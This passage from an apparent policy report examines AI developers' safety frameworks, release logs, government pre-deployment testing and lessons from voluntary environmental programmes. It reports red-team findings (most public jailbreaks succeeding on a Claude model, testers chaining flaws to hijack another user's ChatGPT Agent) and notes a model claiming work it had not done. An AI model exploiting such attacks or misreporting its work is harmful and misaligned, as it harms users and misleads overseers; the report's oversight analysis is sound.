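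The median score was low, at 18%, but the benchmark was deliberately ambitious. To get a more useful measure of what companies could have done, the researchers combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

Some of the companies' lowest scores are on topics they had explicitly promised to cover. In Seoul they agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to take input from trusted outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for deciding how much risk it would accept, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about it. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on putting numbers to their thresholds. No company scored above 50% on having a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short.

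Companies also qualified their promises in ways that outsiders can't assess. Meta, for instance, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", which is largely for Meta to judge.

Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and scored whether it contained a commitment, not how well the company had designed the commitment. A company could therefore score well for having a threshold even if it was far too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 may deserve its place, since it commits to annual outside audits and has a management committee for AI risk, but a score from someone with no part in the drafting would be more credible.

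The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a panel of expert reviewers. It gave them evidence organised under indicators that SaferAI had developed, let them decide how much each indicator mattered, and averaged their grades. xAI got a D for its framework, only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba each got without having one. Those two grades were partly due to reviewers giving the companies some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

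### Where the graders disagree

All the graders ranked Anthropic first, and all complained about vague thresholds. But the Midas Project gave Anthropic a respectable-sounding B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, which sounds like a failure. Much of the difference comes from the standards they chose. The Future of Life Institute also gave Anthropic a B-, but for a later version of its framework, after the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

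The graders also disagree about how Meta and Google DeepMind compare. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead, crediting it with clearer descriptions of how a disaster might unfold and firmer promises to monitor models after launch. The Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider evidence that other graders use, such as safety research and model cards. That explains AI Lab Watch's scores well, but it explains the Future of Life Institute's grades less well, because those in the table cover only frameworks. The institute's reviewers worked from later documents, and Meta's one-point lead is too small to mean much anyway.

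Graders can disagree about whether a commitment exists. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%, the joint highest score, on whether it would put development on hold. They cite a clause under which xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Someone could reasonably read that as a promise about a deployed product only, as a promise that also covers development, or, given the word "may", as no promise.

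These grades don't measure whether a company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It based Anthropic's entry on the company's own answer to a survey.

### What an outsider can check in a threshold

Two clauses about biological weapons show how much the wording matters. One is from OpenAI, which scored 33% in the SaferAI study, and the other is from Magic, an AI coding company that scored 11%. METR reproduces both clauses.

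| Question | OpenAI's "High" threshold | Magic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the model help? | A novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A malicious non-expert, or an expert |
| To do what? | Create a known biological or chemical threat | For the non-expert, make a viable pandemic agent; for the expert, make a new biological threat |
| Compared with what? | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not stated |
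| How much help is too much? | "Meaningful" assistance | Expert-level guidance that makes weapons more accessible or more severe |
| What follows? | No deployment until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Strong safeguards |
| How firm is the threshold? | In force | "Illustrative", with detailed tests to come |

OpenAI's clause is specific enough for an outside researcher to design an experiment. The researcher could recruit people with basic training in biology, give half of them the model and the other half only tools available in 2021, and set both groups a harmless task that requires similar skills. If two out of 20 succeeded without the model and five out of 20 succeeded with it, the researcher still couldn't say whether the model had crossed the threshold, because OpenAI hasn't specified how large a difference would be meaningful.

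OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying major models. An outsider can therefore check whether it classified a model as High and described safeguards for it, but not whether those safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, because OpenAI has set no measure for that. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains, and they can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

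An outsider would struggle even to set up the experiment for Magic's clause. The outcome it describes is in one way more specific than OpenAI's, since a pandemic agent is a narrower category than a known biological or chemical threat. But Magic names no baseline, so it is unclear whether the model has to beat a textbook, a search engine or another company's chatbot. Magic also calls its capability levels illustrative, so a model could exceed one without the company having clearly broken a rule. The company commits to developing detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models, but it doesn't promise to publish them. And since METR found no condition for halting deployment in Magic's policy, even proof that a model had crossed the threshold wouldn't show that releasing it broke a promise.

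A threshold with a number in it can still be hard for outsiders to check. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up its own development is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a comparable step took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months. Outsiders can see when OpenAI releases its models, but not when work on each one began or how much of the acceleration came from AI.

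An outsider can most easily check a number they can measure themselves. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. A tester with access to the model could make 1,000 attempts and count the successes. The company would still have to specify which kinds of attempt count, because a tester who tries only weak ones will find a low success rate. None of the 12 companies had set a measurable standard of this kind for its safeguards against misuse.

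## Checking what happens when a model is released

Pledges and frameworks matter only if they affect what a company does when it has a model ready to launch. An outsider can check this by keeping a release log, a table with one row for each major launch. Each row records when the public could first use the model, when the company published its system card, whether outsiders tested the model before release, how long they had, and whether the launch changed as a result.

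### Building the log

Companies and their critics count these things differently, so the log needs some rules. The launch date should be the first day any member of the public could use the model, whatever the company called that version. The system card's date should be the day outsiders could read it. The log should include a saved copy of the card, because companies revise their cards. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later xAI corrected the results of four evaluations. A change to a launch should count only if someone with knowledge of the tests connects the change to them, since companies also delay models for commercial reasons or because of ordinary bugs.

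In the table, a dash marks an entry that remains open.

| Model | Launch | System card | Outside testing before launch | Time allowed | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Same day | The team that became METR | – | None |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | Same day | None by the UK institute | – | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Same day | UK institute; METR, briefly | – | None |
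| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | Same day | US and UK institutes | "Limited period" | None |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | Same day | US and UK institutes | "Limited period" | None |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 22 days later | – | – | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later; fuller version after 34 | UK institute only after launch; timing of others unstated | – | None |
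| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Brief | – | – | None |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | – | – | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Same day | US and UK institutes, on safeguards | – | Stronger safeguards |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | None at launch; one dated 42 days later | – | – | None |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Same day | UK institute, on safeguards | Some time between May and August | Improved safeguards |
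| Mythos (Anthropic) | Postponed, spring 2026 | – | – | – | Delay, after the company's own tests |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 9 July 2026 | None at launch | – | – | None |

OpenAI published GPT-4's system card four months before the first White House commitments, so the practice of publishing system cards is older than the pledges. Readers can't tell from the log how common late reports are, because it overrepresents launches that caused a dispute or that governments tested.

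### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. On 2 April it told a reporter that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that none had appeared a week later. Google's head of product for Gemini had meanwhile said that this was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback from a limited rollout, and that Google would publish a card when the model went into production. But TIME pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

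The card appeared on 16 April, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but had not yet reached a dangerous level. It also mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google answered that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). However, it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the launch. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

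The charge against Google is stronger under one clause of the Seoul text than under another. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline from the campaign group that published the letter, cites both. The first clause requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it did test before release, and a late model card doesn't prove otherwise. PauseAI itself accuses Google only of violating the spirit of this clause. The second requires companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing risks. PauseAI has a better case here, because Google didn't answer direct questions about this in April and gave TIME an answer only in August, although the clause sets no deadline.

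Press accounts alone are not reliable enough to base a log on. TIME reported that the first Gemini card was eight pages long, while Nolan reported six. Both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI's explanation was that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch, but for those three weeks the public had no safety report to check that claim against. That spring, OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, because it was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini.

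The publication date of Grok 4's model card is harder to establish. xAI launched the model late on 9 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records* (2025). Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) reported that it still had no system card eight days later. On 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had still published no safety report, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after that date. The gap between launch and publication was therefore about six weeks if the card's date is right, and more than seven if TIME was right. TIME reports no explanation from xAI. OpenAI's explanation would hardly have applied, because the card describes Grok 4 as state of the art on difficult benchmarks. xAI also launched the model while its safety framework was still a draft.

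xAI's record since then has been uneven. It dated xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November and reported there that the model answered 7% of harmful requests in a test of refusals when reasoning, and 5% when not. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation. Then in July 2026 the company launched Grok 4.5 without a card, according to Forkast, which contrasted this with OpenAI's detailed card for GPT-5.6. In that card OpenAI had disclosed that its model sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. A month later xAI was publishing cards again, with Grok 4.6. A log with only one xAI launch could give either a good or a bad impression of the company, depending on the launch.

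### What developers agreed with governments

Much of the argument about government testing goes back to the Bletchley summit of November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place. The text doesn't commit any company to handing over a model, and it sets no minimum period for testing. News coverage described a much firmer agreement to let governments test models before release.

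Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented this as a commitment to test new models together before their release. The companies soon fell short of that standard. In April 2024, Politico credited only Google DeepMind with giving the UK institute early access. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that Anthropic had released Claude 3 the month before without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

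UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, was more positive. It described "real engagement" from leading companies and said the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. This is compatible with Politico's report, since access from a single developer would lead to about one such test.

Anthropic had changed its practice by June, when it released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UK institute tested a nearly final version and shared its results with its US counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the model card's account of this testing but suggests that the institute's access was shallow. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Testers without such techniques may miss dangerous abilities that determined users find later.

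On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements to give its US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release.

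The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the changes were meant to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Developers now often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so shallow access is less of a concern.

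CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on leading models that companies had not released. The public log contains government results for only a few launches. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of industry influence, and that their focus on national security neglects concerns such as privacy.

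### What the testers found and what changed

The US and UK institutes ran their first joint tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on o1, comparing each with several models already available. The table gives the results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model in brackets.

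| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Small differences in these results mean little, and Claude trailed the best comparison model by only one of the 40 public hacking challenges. o1's lead is more interesting because it included three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, both models performed about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. Claude sometimes beat human experts when the US testers gave it specialist software.

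The most worrying result was that most of the publicly known jailbreaks the US institute tried on Claude worked. The UK institute also routinely got past the safeguards. The testers told Anthropic before the launch, but Anthropic released the model anyway, and NIST mentions no change to the launch. It would be easy to read too much into this, because other models had the same weakness and the testers examined only the safeguards built into the model, while a developer may have others around it. But the agreement did not publicly specify any test result that would have required Anthropic to wait. The published evaluation of o1 does not cover safeguards at all.

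The version of o1 that OpenAI provided for testing had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. NIST warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and it made no claims about other versions. If a release log records only that a model was "tested before launch," readers won't learn about these limitations from it.

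Customers also had to wait for the findings, which NIST published 28 days after the upgraded Claude launched and 13 days after o1 did. The tests could inform the developer's decision to release a model, but customers who started using it on the first day had to decide without the results.

The evidence that testing changed products is better for 2025. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the findings strengthened its defences. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, so testers could look for ways to misuse the models in biology.

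CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case. CyberScoop reports that its testers found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first considered useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. The companies are the main source for these accounts and had an interest in publicizing them, but NIST also attributes concrete security improvements at both companies to the testing.

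These were all changes to safeguards. No launch in the log from 2023 to 2025 is known to have been delayed by a government tester's findings. The one clear delay before summer 2026 came from a company's own tests. Anthropic postponed the release of Mythos after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*.

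### How long testers get

Few entries in the log include the length of testing, so we can't tell from it whether companies are giving testers less and less time, as critics often complain. NIST describes the length of both joint tests only as "a limited period" and adds that more time could have broadened the findings and changed the conclusions.

The best-known short test was OpenAI's one-week internal check of GPT-4o. A whistleblower quoted by Transformer said of the process, "We basically failed". Between May and August 2025, the UK institute worked with OpenAI on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. These cases differ too much to form a trend, because the first was a company's full set of tests before a launch and the second was a project on a single kind of misuse that ran alongside development.

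To measure a trend, outsiders would need to know when testers first received a model, which version they had and when the company decided to launch. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google asked for part of this information, the exact testing timeline for every release. The total number of testing days would not be enough, because testers could learn more in a week with a nearly final model without safeguards than in a month with an early version that refuses their requests.

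### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A release log covers individual launches. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares how much companies disclose about their models more generally. Each edition scores companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Method |
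|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised indicators, many of them stricter; researchers collected the information for six companies |

The method changed each time, so the scores alone don't show that transparency rose and then collapsed. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports, and in them each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public did learn more, but partly because the researchers had asked. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the 21-point rise to this change in method.

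The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics and set stricter standards for several old ones, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. Four of the companies were new to the index, and two of those, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with scores of 14. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

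Some of the decline appears to be real. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, while Anthropic lost only five points and IBM and Writer improved, all under the same new indicators. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025. The most direct evidence is a change that new scoring could not have produced. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

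Even so, the index is only limited evidence about launches, and its drop from 58 to 41 doesn't show that companies tested their models less. About a third of the 2025 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. They also found that only some companies let outsiders test a model before release.

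### Launches that fall outside a promise

Whether OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 holds up depends on which models its promise covered. The July 2023 White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues quote them, applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, the promise very probably covered GPT-4.1, and OpenAI owed the public a report. If it means the day of each release, OpenAI could point to stronger models and would not owe a report. A company could then keep releasing models just behind the best available without the promise ever applying.

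The word "overall" leaves another gap, because a model that is worse than its rivals at most tasks but better at finding software flaws could be more dangerous without being more powerful overall. Google could hardly use either reading as an excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as beating competitors by "meaningful margins". A log should therefore include every major launch and separately note any company claim that a promise did not apply.

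Labels such as "preview" and "experimental" make it unclear when a model was released. On 16 April 2025, the day it published the model card, Google began offering a "Preview" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that PauseAI describes as essentially the same as the experimental one. The card was on time if the preview counts as the release, but 22 days late if the experimental version of 25 March does. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. This seems right, since a user faces the same risks whatever the label. Limited releases are still useful if they really are limited. A trial with a few hundred selected testers is a form of staged release, and a log should list it separately from the public launch.

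Launches inside a company are the hardest to log. A developer's staff can use a new model months before customers see it, and promises about "release" don't clearly cover that use. Yet someone can steal an internal model's weights, and the model can act on the outside world. The test model that submitted visa applications, according to the State Department, was still inside Anthropic. CAISI's evaluations confirm that companies hold leading models they have not released, but NIST's announcement doesn't name them. Outsiders could log such models only if developers disclosed when staff first used each one and which tests they had finished by then.

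## Telling compliance from effect

OpenAI was already publishing system cards before it promised the White House that it would report on its models' safety. A release log can therefore show that OpenAI kept the promise, but not whether it would have stopped publishing them without the promise.

Researchers call what would have happened otherwise the counterfactual. They can estimate it but not observe it. Most of the experience with such estimates comes from environmental policy, where companies promised to pollute less, with no penalty for failing, decades before anyone asked AI developers for pledges. Researchers in that field have had far better data than anyone has on AI, but they still disagree about one of the programmes they have studied most.

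### Why companies sign what they already do

Signing a voluntary commitment is easiest for a company that already does what the commitment requires. The company gets credit without changing anything, and it will later have an excellent record of compliance. This is a form of self-selection, in which the companies that choose to join a programme differ from those that don't. Harrison (2002), in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, argues that self-selection and poor data have led people to overstate how well voluntary programmes work.

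Self-selection can also hide an effect. Harrison cites an argument from research on 1970s energy-saving schemes that the people who joined had the most to gain and would otherwise have done less to save energy than everyone else. Comparing them with people who stayed out would make the scheme look weaker than it was. She thinks this happens mainly where a programme pays subsidies, and that without subsidies, those who have already borne the costs are the most likely to join. AI pledges come without subsidies, so comparing companies that signed with those that didn't seems more likely to overstate the pledges' effect, although a company with a bad safety record might also sign to improve its reputation.

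Harrison lists three reasons why a company might voluntarily cut pollution: to save money, to please customers and investors, or to head off regulation. The first two apply with or without a pledge. An AI developer that guards its model weights to keep them from competitors would do so without a promise to the White House. In the third case, the company may be responding to the threat of regulation rather than to the pledge. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two-thirds of industry respondents said the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements was the chance to avoid or postpone regulation.

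A promise can also be easy to keep because the target is close to where the company was heading anyway. In 1995, German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 they had already met most of their commitments. According to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, only the cement industry had good enough records to compare with earlier years. Its fuel efficiency improved about as much each year under the pledge as it had on average over the previous two decades, so at least in cement, the pledge seems to have added very little.

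### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 20 AI companies sign a pledge to publish safety reports with their new models, and 20 similar companies do not. The table shows the share of each group that publishes reports.

| | Two years before signing | At signing | Two years after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Non-signers | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Gap | 15 points | 20 points | 25 points |

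The rise in reporting among signers, from 40% to 70%, combines any effect of the pledge with the effects of everything else that happened in those two years, including new laws, pressure from customers and more dangerous models. The government that arranged the pledge would probably announce the full rise of 30 percentage points. Non-signers improved by 25 points without promising anything, which suggests that signers would have improved a good deal without the pledge too.

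Signers were already 20 points ahead on the day they signed, so comparing the two groups only at the end, when the gap is 25 points, would overstate the effect of signing.

A better method is to compare the changes, which researchers call difference-in-differences:

(70 − 40) − (45 − 20) = 5 percentage points

Comparing signers' improvement with non-signers' removes the effects of any lasting difference between the groups, such as signers having larger safety teams, and of any event that affects both groups equally. The comparison is valid only if, without the pledge, signers would have improved by as many points as non-signers did.

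The first column of the table gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In the two years before the pledge, signers improved by 15 points and non-signers by 10, so signers were already gaining five points on non-signers every two years. They kept gaining at the same rate after signing. If that trend would have continued without the pledge, the best estimate of the pledge's effect is zero.

The estimate can also be too low if the pledge led non-signers to improve, because the comparison subtracts their whole improvement from the signers'. Suppose that customers got used to signers' reports and began to demand them from every company, and that this accounts for 10 of the non-signers' 25 points. Without the pledge, non-signers would have improved by only 15 points. Subtracting 15 instead of 25 raises the estimated effect on signers from 5 points to 15, or from zero to 10 after allowing for the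 earlier trend.

Five points is also just one company out of 20. If a single signer had missed a report, the simple difference-in-differences estimate would have been zero as well.

### Late signers and companies that leave

If some companies sign later than others, researchers can use the late signers as a comparison group until they join. This avoids comparing signers with companies that never sign, which may differ from them in other ways. The method works only if early signers have enough time to change before the others join, and if the order of signing is unrelated to safety. If a government approaches the most advanced developers first, or if the best-prepared companies volunteer first, early and late signers may also differ in ways that affect their safety practices regardless of signing.

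Researchers can also study what happens when a company leaves a pledge or a government drops one. If a developer stops using outside testers soon after withdrawing, the pledge may have been the reason it used them. But the company may have decided to cut its testing first and withdrawn for that reason. A practice that continues is even harder to interpret. The pledge may never have mattered, or the company may have used it to justify hiring a team and building tools that it then had no reason to discard.

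Harrison adds a more demanding comparison, between a voluntary programme and the policy a government might otherwise have adopted. A pledge could be better than nothing but worse than the law a legislature would otherwise have passed. She observes that people tend to judge regulation against perfect compliance and voluntary programmes against no progress, which makes voluntary programmes look better.

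### Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles AI companies' safety frameworks in several ways. The main American trade association for chemical makers created it in October 1989, after years of falling public trust and the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

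The codes didn't specify how much pollution was acceptable. Companies set their own targets, and a company could technically meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

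*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. This was possible because US law had required factories to report toxic chemical releases since 1987, whether or not they belonged to a voluntary programme. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

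The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level. This kept firms from looking bad just because they were large or did dirtier work, such as making synthetic fibres rather than bottling industrial gases.

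The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest. They also polluted more than similar firms, so in this case companies were not just committing to what they already did. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms had more to gain from advice on how to improve and from the protection membership gave their reputations.

Relative to their peers, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before, but non-members accounted for the acceleration. Members improved at about the same rate as they had before the programme. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

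King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms that they had not measured. In this analysis, membership had no significant effect on performance. The result depends on the fairly small number of firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, since membership did not change for the others. The researchers therefore caution against claiming too strongly that the programme slowed its members down. They are more confident that it did not speed them up relative to non-members.

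There are reasonable objections even to this more modest conclusion. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. They may also have improved in ways the emissions data don't capture, such as preventing accidents. King and Lenox themselves raise the objection that matters most for AI, which is that their results may mean Responsible Care had a greater positive effect on non-members than on members, perhaps because it drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the gap between the two groups is a poor measure of how much the programme achieved overall.

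### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Around 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and the agency did not require individual targets. Participants got publicity, technical information and certificates. The EPA reported that the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

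That success is hard to interpret for two reasons. The EPA measured reductions from 1988, three years before it invited anyone to take part, so any reductions between 1988 and 1991 counted towards the target. Some of the later reductions were also compulsory. According to the article in Resources, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act both caused some of the decline.

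Economists have tried to isolate the programme's contribution and have reached opposite conclusions. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After adjusting for which firms chose to join, they found that taking part led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. The drop in current returns suggests that participants were spending money on something beyond signing up.

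Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturing firms from 19 industry groups that were invited to join the programme, using data from 1991 to 1995. (This is Neha Khanna, not the Madhu Khanna of the earlier study.) They concluded that an independent trend explained the fall in emissions, and that the programme did not directly cause it.

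Both results could be right. Chemical firms may have responded to the programme while other manufacturers did not. Or the programme may have led firms to make cuts by 1993 that they would otherwise have made by 1995. A study of the first two years would then find an effect, while a study of all four might not. Speeding up a reduction has some value, but much less than causing one that would never have happened. Similarly, a pledge might lead an AI developer to publish its first safety framework a year earlier than planned.

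In a later paper, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied individual facilities instead of firms. Among 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 participating companies, they compared those that had made their own commitments to the EPA with those that had not. They again found that emissions fell for reasons unrelated to participation.

This comparison could miss an effect of 33/50 as a whole. Vidovic and Khanna point out that a company intending to keep its pledge would have to cut its combined emissions even if none of its facilities had made a separate commitment. If it made those cuts across all its plants, the committed plants would look no better than the others, even though the pledge had worked. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an individual plant's commitment made no difference than that the company's pledge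 made none.

A year later, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants did cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect shrank when the researchers used data on which firms, rather than which facilities, had joined. Economists had still not settled whether the programme worked 21 years after it began, despite having data that thousands of factories were required to report.

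### How much voluntary programmes usually achieve

Reviews of other programmes suggest modest effects at best. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 that measured environmental performance, and found that participants did no better than non-participants. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a news report on their work, quotes Darnall as blaming weak goals and saying that companies outside the programmes may have set themselves harder ones.

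The case studies described in Resources are a little more encouraging. Their estimates range from no effect to a 28% improvement, with 33/50 well above the rest. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10%, typically around 5%. In Climate Wise, an American programme to reduce greenhouse gases, any difference between participants and similar firms disappeared after two years.

Across the case studies, larger incentives did more to increase the number of companies that joined than to increase how much each one improved. Denmark rebated almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that agreed to improve their efficiency, and firms that broke the agreement had to repay the full rebate. Even so, studies found reductions of only 2% to 8%.

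We can't use these percentages to estimate how much an AI pledge would achieve. Saving energy usually saves money, while a developer that delays a model loses sales and may let a competitor get ahead. The editors' conclusion seems to apply to AI better than their numbers do. They found it hard to argue for voluntary programmes where there is a clear desire for major changes in behaviour.

### Threats and surveillance

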